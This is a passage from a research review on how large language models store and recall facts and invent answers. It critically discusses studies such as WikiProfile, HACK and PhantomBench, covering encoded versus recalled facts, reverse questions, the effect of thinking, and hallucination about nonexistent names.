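WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts, each linking two things that a Wikipedia article mentions one after the other. The article on the Scottish band Love and Money, for example, names three founding members and then the bassist, Bobby Paterson. Ten test items cover each fact:

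- Two give the model the article's text up to Paterson's name. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, it answers a question added at the end.
- Four are questions without the article. Two ask for the bassist, and two ask in reverse for the band that Paterson helped to form. Each pair has one wording close to the article's and one more casual.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

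A model answers each item eight times, and another model grades the answers. The score for an item is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

which leaves out refusals and partly correct answers. A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two items with the article. It counts as known if g is above 0.5 on all four questions. Encoded therefore means roughly the same as stored, provided that the model didn't guess.

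Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on the questions with and without thinking, the text that many recent models write before they answer. They measured encoding only without thinking, so that a model had less chance to work out the missing fact from other facts. The table gives percentages of all facts, and its last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
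|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts although it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Thinking recovered more than half of these in both models. Across all the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of those that were not encoded.

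Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. If thinking instead helped by producing more varied answers, one of which happened to be right, the answers should become less consistent. In the models trained to think, they became more consistent. In the Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, correct answers turned up more often but less consistently, so variety may be the better explanation there.

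### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues compared the 20% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages with the 20% from the most visited. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. Thinking reduced this gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

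The bioS experiments suggest this may be because a model that has seen a fact in only a few wordings can store it without being able to produce it from a short question. A popular subject appears on many pages in many wordings, while a rare one may appear only in its Wikipedia article and copies of it. WikiProfile can't separate the effect of varied wording from that of frequency, because it relies on page views, which measure neither.

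Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the same direction as the article and 74% when asked in reverse, and thinking cut the difference from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, nine of the 13 models did better in reverse, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

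That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The reverse question about Paterson offers four bands, including Love and Money and Deacon Blue. A model that has learned only the link from band to bassist could check each band and pick the one that fits. It wouldn't need a link from Paterson back to the band, the kind of link that Berglund and colleagues' experiments with invented celebrities suggest is missing.

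### Could the models have guessed?

The high encoding rates apply to facts that models are especially likely to have stored. Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and many other sites copy it. Calderon and colleagues also looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that even small models could be tested. A rate of 95% on such facts is weak evidence that models have encoded local history, company records or facts about people without a Wikipedia page.

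The article's text might also give the answer away, since it averages 116 words. A language model screened out facts that seemed trivial or easy to guess, but the benchmark has no unseen facts to measure how often guessing succeeds. If GPT-5 could correctly guess half of the facts it hadn't stored, its score of 95.3% would mean it had stored about 91%. If it had stored only 60%, it would have to guess 88% of the rest correctly. The smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of the facts from the same texts, so the answers can't be that obvious, although GPT-5 can infer much more from a passage. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the largest models' high scores, but it could explain much of the smallest model's score.

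The definitions also make the gap between encoded and known facts look larger, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two items, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model had an independent 95% chance of passing each item, 99.8% of its facts would count as encoded and only 81% as known, even though all the items were equally hard. Real results are not independent, so the effect is smaller. GPT-5 also failed at least one of the two forward questions for 17% of its encoded facts, so the reverse questions don't account for the whole gap.

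No published study seems to have run such a test on a model whose exposure to each fact is known. The closest check tested exact wording instead of facts. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete word for word. They deleted every exact copy from the training text and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also removed passages that overlapped only partly, the share fell to about 1%. Most of the remaining completions came from near copies or from predictable patterns such as counting.

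*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model, which completed 74.4% of the test passages without having seen them verbatim. So completing a passage is poor evidence that a model read that exact passage. This is less of a problem for WikiProfile, because a near copy of an article usually contains the same facts.

For facts, the nearest equivalent is Hubble, whose models completed planted biographies almost perfectly when given the full preceding text but did much worse when given only a name. Hubble also has biographies that its models never saw. Running WikiProfile's items on both the planted and the unseen biographies would show how often a model "encodes" a fact it was never given.

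### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

WikiProfile finds facts that a model can produce only with help. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied facts that a model normally produces easily but sometimes gets wrong. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They collected six answers to each question, one with greedy decoding and five by sampling. They treated a fact as known if all six were right and as missing if all six were wrong. Few questions fell in between.

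Then they asked the known questions again, with different text before each question. Some prompts asked for accuracy, some adopted a hesitant persona, some described two students who only needed to pass a test, and some imitated ordinary requests for help. The models got 3 to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama had correctly answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox".

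Simhi and colleagues checked their division of errors into two groups by using steering, which changes a model's internal state while it answers. They shifted the state away from its average for wrong answers and towards its average for correct ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on known facts but only 5 to 7% of those on missing facts. The difference supports the distinction, although most errors in both groups remained. Some facts classed as missing may have been stored in the model.

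The models made between 9 and 43% of their errors on known facts with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. Methods that abstain when a model seems uncertain miss many of these errors. Two models shared at most 16% of their errors on facts that both knew, so a list of difficult questions for one model would be of little use for another.

*HACK* and WikiProfile differ widely on how common misrecall is. In *HACK*, Llama wrongly answered about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it knew when the prompts imitated ordinary requests. These misrecalls were about 3% of all the questions. Llama lacked the answers to another 31%, according to the six-answer test, so misrecalls made up roughly a tenth of the two groups combined. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 had encoded three-quarters of the facts it failed to recall even with thinking. Part of the difference is due to the models, since the smaller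 Gemma models in WikiProfile had mostly failed to encode the facts they got wrong. But much of it is due to the definitions, because *HACK* counts a fact as missing if a model can produce it only with the original article.

In another WikiProfile result, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall performance between close and casual wordings in 104 statistical tests. This is compatible with prompts affecting Kim and colleagues' re-elicitation test, which depends on individual facts. A new wording can help a model recall some facts and keep it from recalling others without changing the total.

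Very small hints can also bring out an answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* reports that supplying the first token of the correct answer fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors made by 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The share was 40 to 50% in all but the three weakest models, so it didn't shrink with size. Some of these corrections must be guesses, but the models also had some relevant knowledge. In the control experiment, they continued the correct first token more confidently than an equally likely wrong one in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

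### Questions about things that don't exist

The closest large-scale test of invention uses names that refer to nothing. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 such names from real ones. For technical terms, they replaced half of the words with blends or with words from other terms, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, they combined a common pattern such as "Battle for" with a rarer item such as "Wagner". They then searched Dolma, a public collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens, and kept only names that had no exact match in any of four capitalisation styles.

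The questions covered whether each thing exists, what it is, and when and where it happened or originated. Another model judged whether each answer abstained. Expressing doubt or suggesting a different name counted as abstaining, and every other answer counted as a hallucination. Of the six models tested on the full set, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 93% of the questions and Gemma 3 12B on 27%. The next table shows how often models failed to abstain in a sample of 1,200 invented events, places and works.

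| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 24% | 16% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

GPT-OSS usually answered correctly when asked directly whether an invented event had happened, but it still gave a location when asked where the event took place. The second question presupposes that the event happened. When asked for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", Gemma answered North Tarrytown, New York.

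Some of the errors counted as hallucinations are less serious than that label suggests. Jung and Gonen's invented terms include "levamisole dermatitis", which a reader could reasonably take to mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. A model that gave this meaning without a caveat would be counted as hallucinating, though its error is easier to excuse than an invented date or place.

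The reasoning models invented more than most of the others, which seems at odds with WikiProfile, where thinking helped. But they differ from the other models in more than thinking. GPT-OSS invented less at medium effort than at low effort, though at medium effort it often ran out of space before answering, and those cases aren't counted. So the experiment doesn't show whether thinking itself makes a model invent more.

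A model can abstain often without recognising what is unknown. The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Jung and Gonen also compared invented names with rare real names (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, type of name and question, abstention on invented names correlated strongly with abstention on rare names (0.76) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.32). They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones. The correlation supports this for comparing models, but it doesn't show that models abstain equally often on both, and an answer about a rare real thing can be correct.

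An answer that abstains can still contain falsehoods. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining answers, all of which count as successes in the hallucination rate, and found specific claims about related subjects in 23 of them. In 11 of those 23, or 17% of all 64, at least one claim was false or concerned something that doesn't exist.

The newest commercial models in PhantomBench are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, while WikiProfile includes models up to Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced these and could have quite different rates. Newer or larger models aren't necessarily better. GPT-5.2 encoded and recalled fewer WikiProfile facts than GPT-5, and the largest Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models in PhantomBench invented more than some smaller ones.

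### How well do the two kinds of evidence match?

| Question | Controlled experiments | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the original context bring out facts that a short question doesn't? | Yes, often most of them | Yes, for a minority of Wikipedia facts in the strongest models |
| Do reverse questions fail? | Almost always, if training used one order | Somewhat more often than forward questions |
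| Does writing more before answering help? | Yes, when the answer depends on an intermediate fact | Yes, even for single facts |
| Do models give specific answers about unknown names? | Yes, often confidently | Yes, but the rate varies greatly |
| Do models use signs that a name is unknown? | Only partly | Often only when asked whether the thing exists |
| Does more caution cost correct answers? | Yes, in refusal training | Probably, since cautious models also abstain more on real things |

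The results on failed retrieval agree in direction but differ in size, and differences in the training text could explain much of that gap. The basic bioS model was trained on each fact in one fixed context, while a large model's training text gives a famous fact in many wordings and often in both orders. The results match most closely for rare facts, which probably appear in fewer wordings. In bioS, a model could also complete a biography from earlier details without having linked the fact to the person's name. WikiProfile gives the model similar details, so some of its "recall failures" may be missing links of this kind. Thinking could make up for them by letting the model write out the missing context first.

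There is less evidence on later training. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on a specialised subject, a model's score on open TriviaQA questions fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. This resembles the controlled experiments in which facts seemed lost and then returned. But the multiple-choice tests covered other facts, so the comparison doesn't show that the model still stored the TriviaQA answers.

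For invention, the main difference between the small models and today's large ones is post-training. Zucchet and colleagues' small model had no way to abstain, while the models in PhantomBench had all been trained as assistants. The variation among the PhantomBench models suggests that post-training matters at least as much as what a model has stored. This fits the experiments in which the answers to unfamiliar training questions shaped a model's guesses. Wang and colleagues tested large models on SimpleQA and found that strong associations make errors harder to detect, though there too nobody knows which facts the models had stored.

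Some results from the controlled experiments have no counterpart yet in studies of today's large models. Testing the monofact bound or the effect of limited memory would require counts from the training text. It would be easier to study whether a model bases its invented answers on what it learned about similar names, because Jung and Gonen build their invented names from parts of real ones. Researchers could check whether a model places a made-up film festival in the city of a real festival with a similar name more often than in the cities of other festivals.
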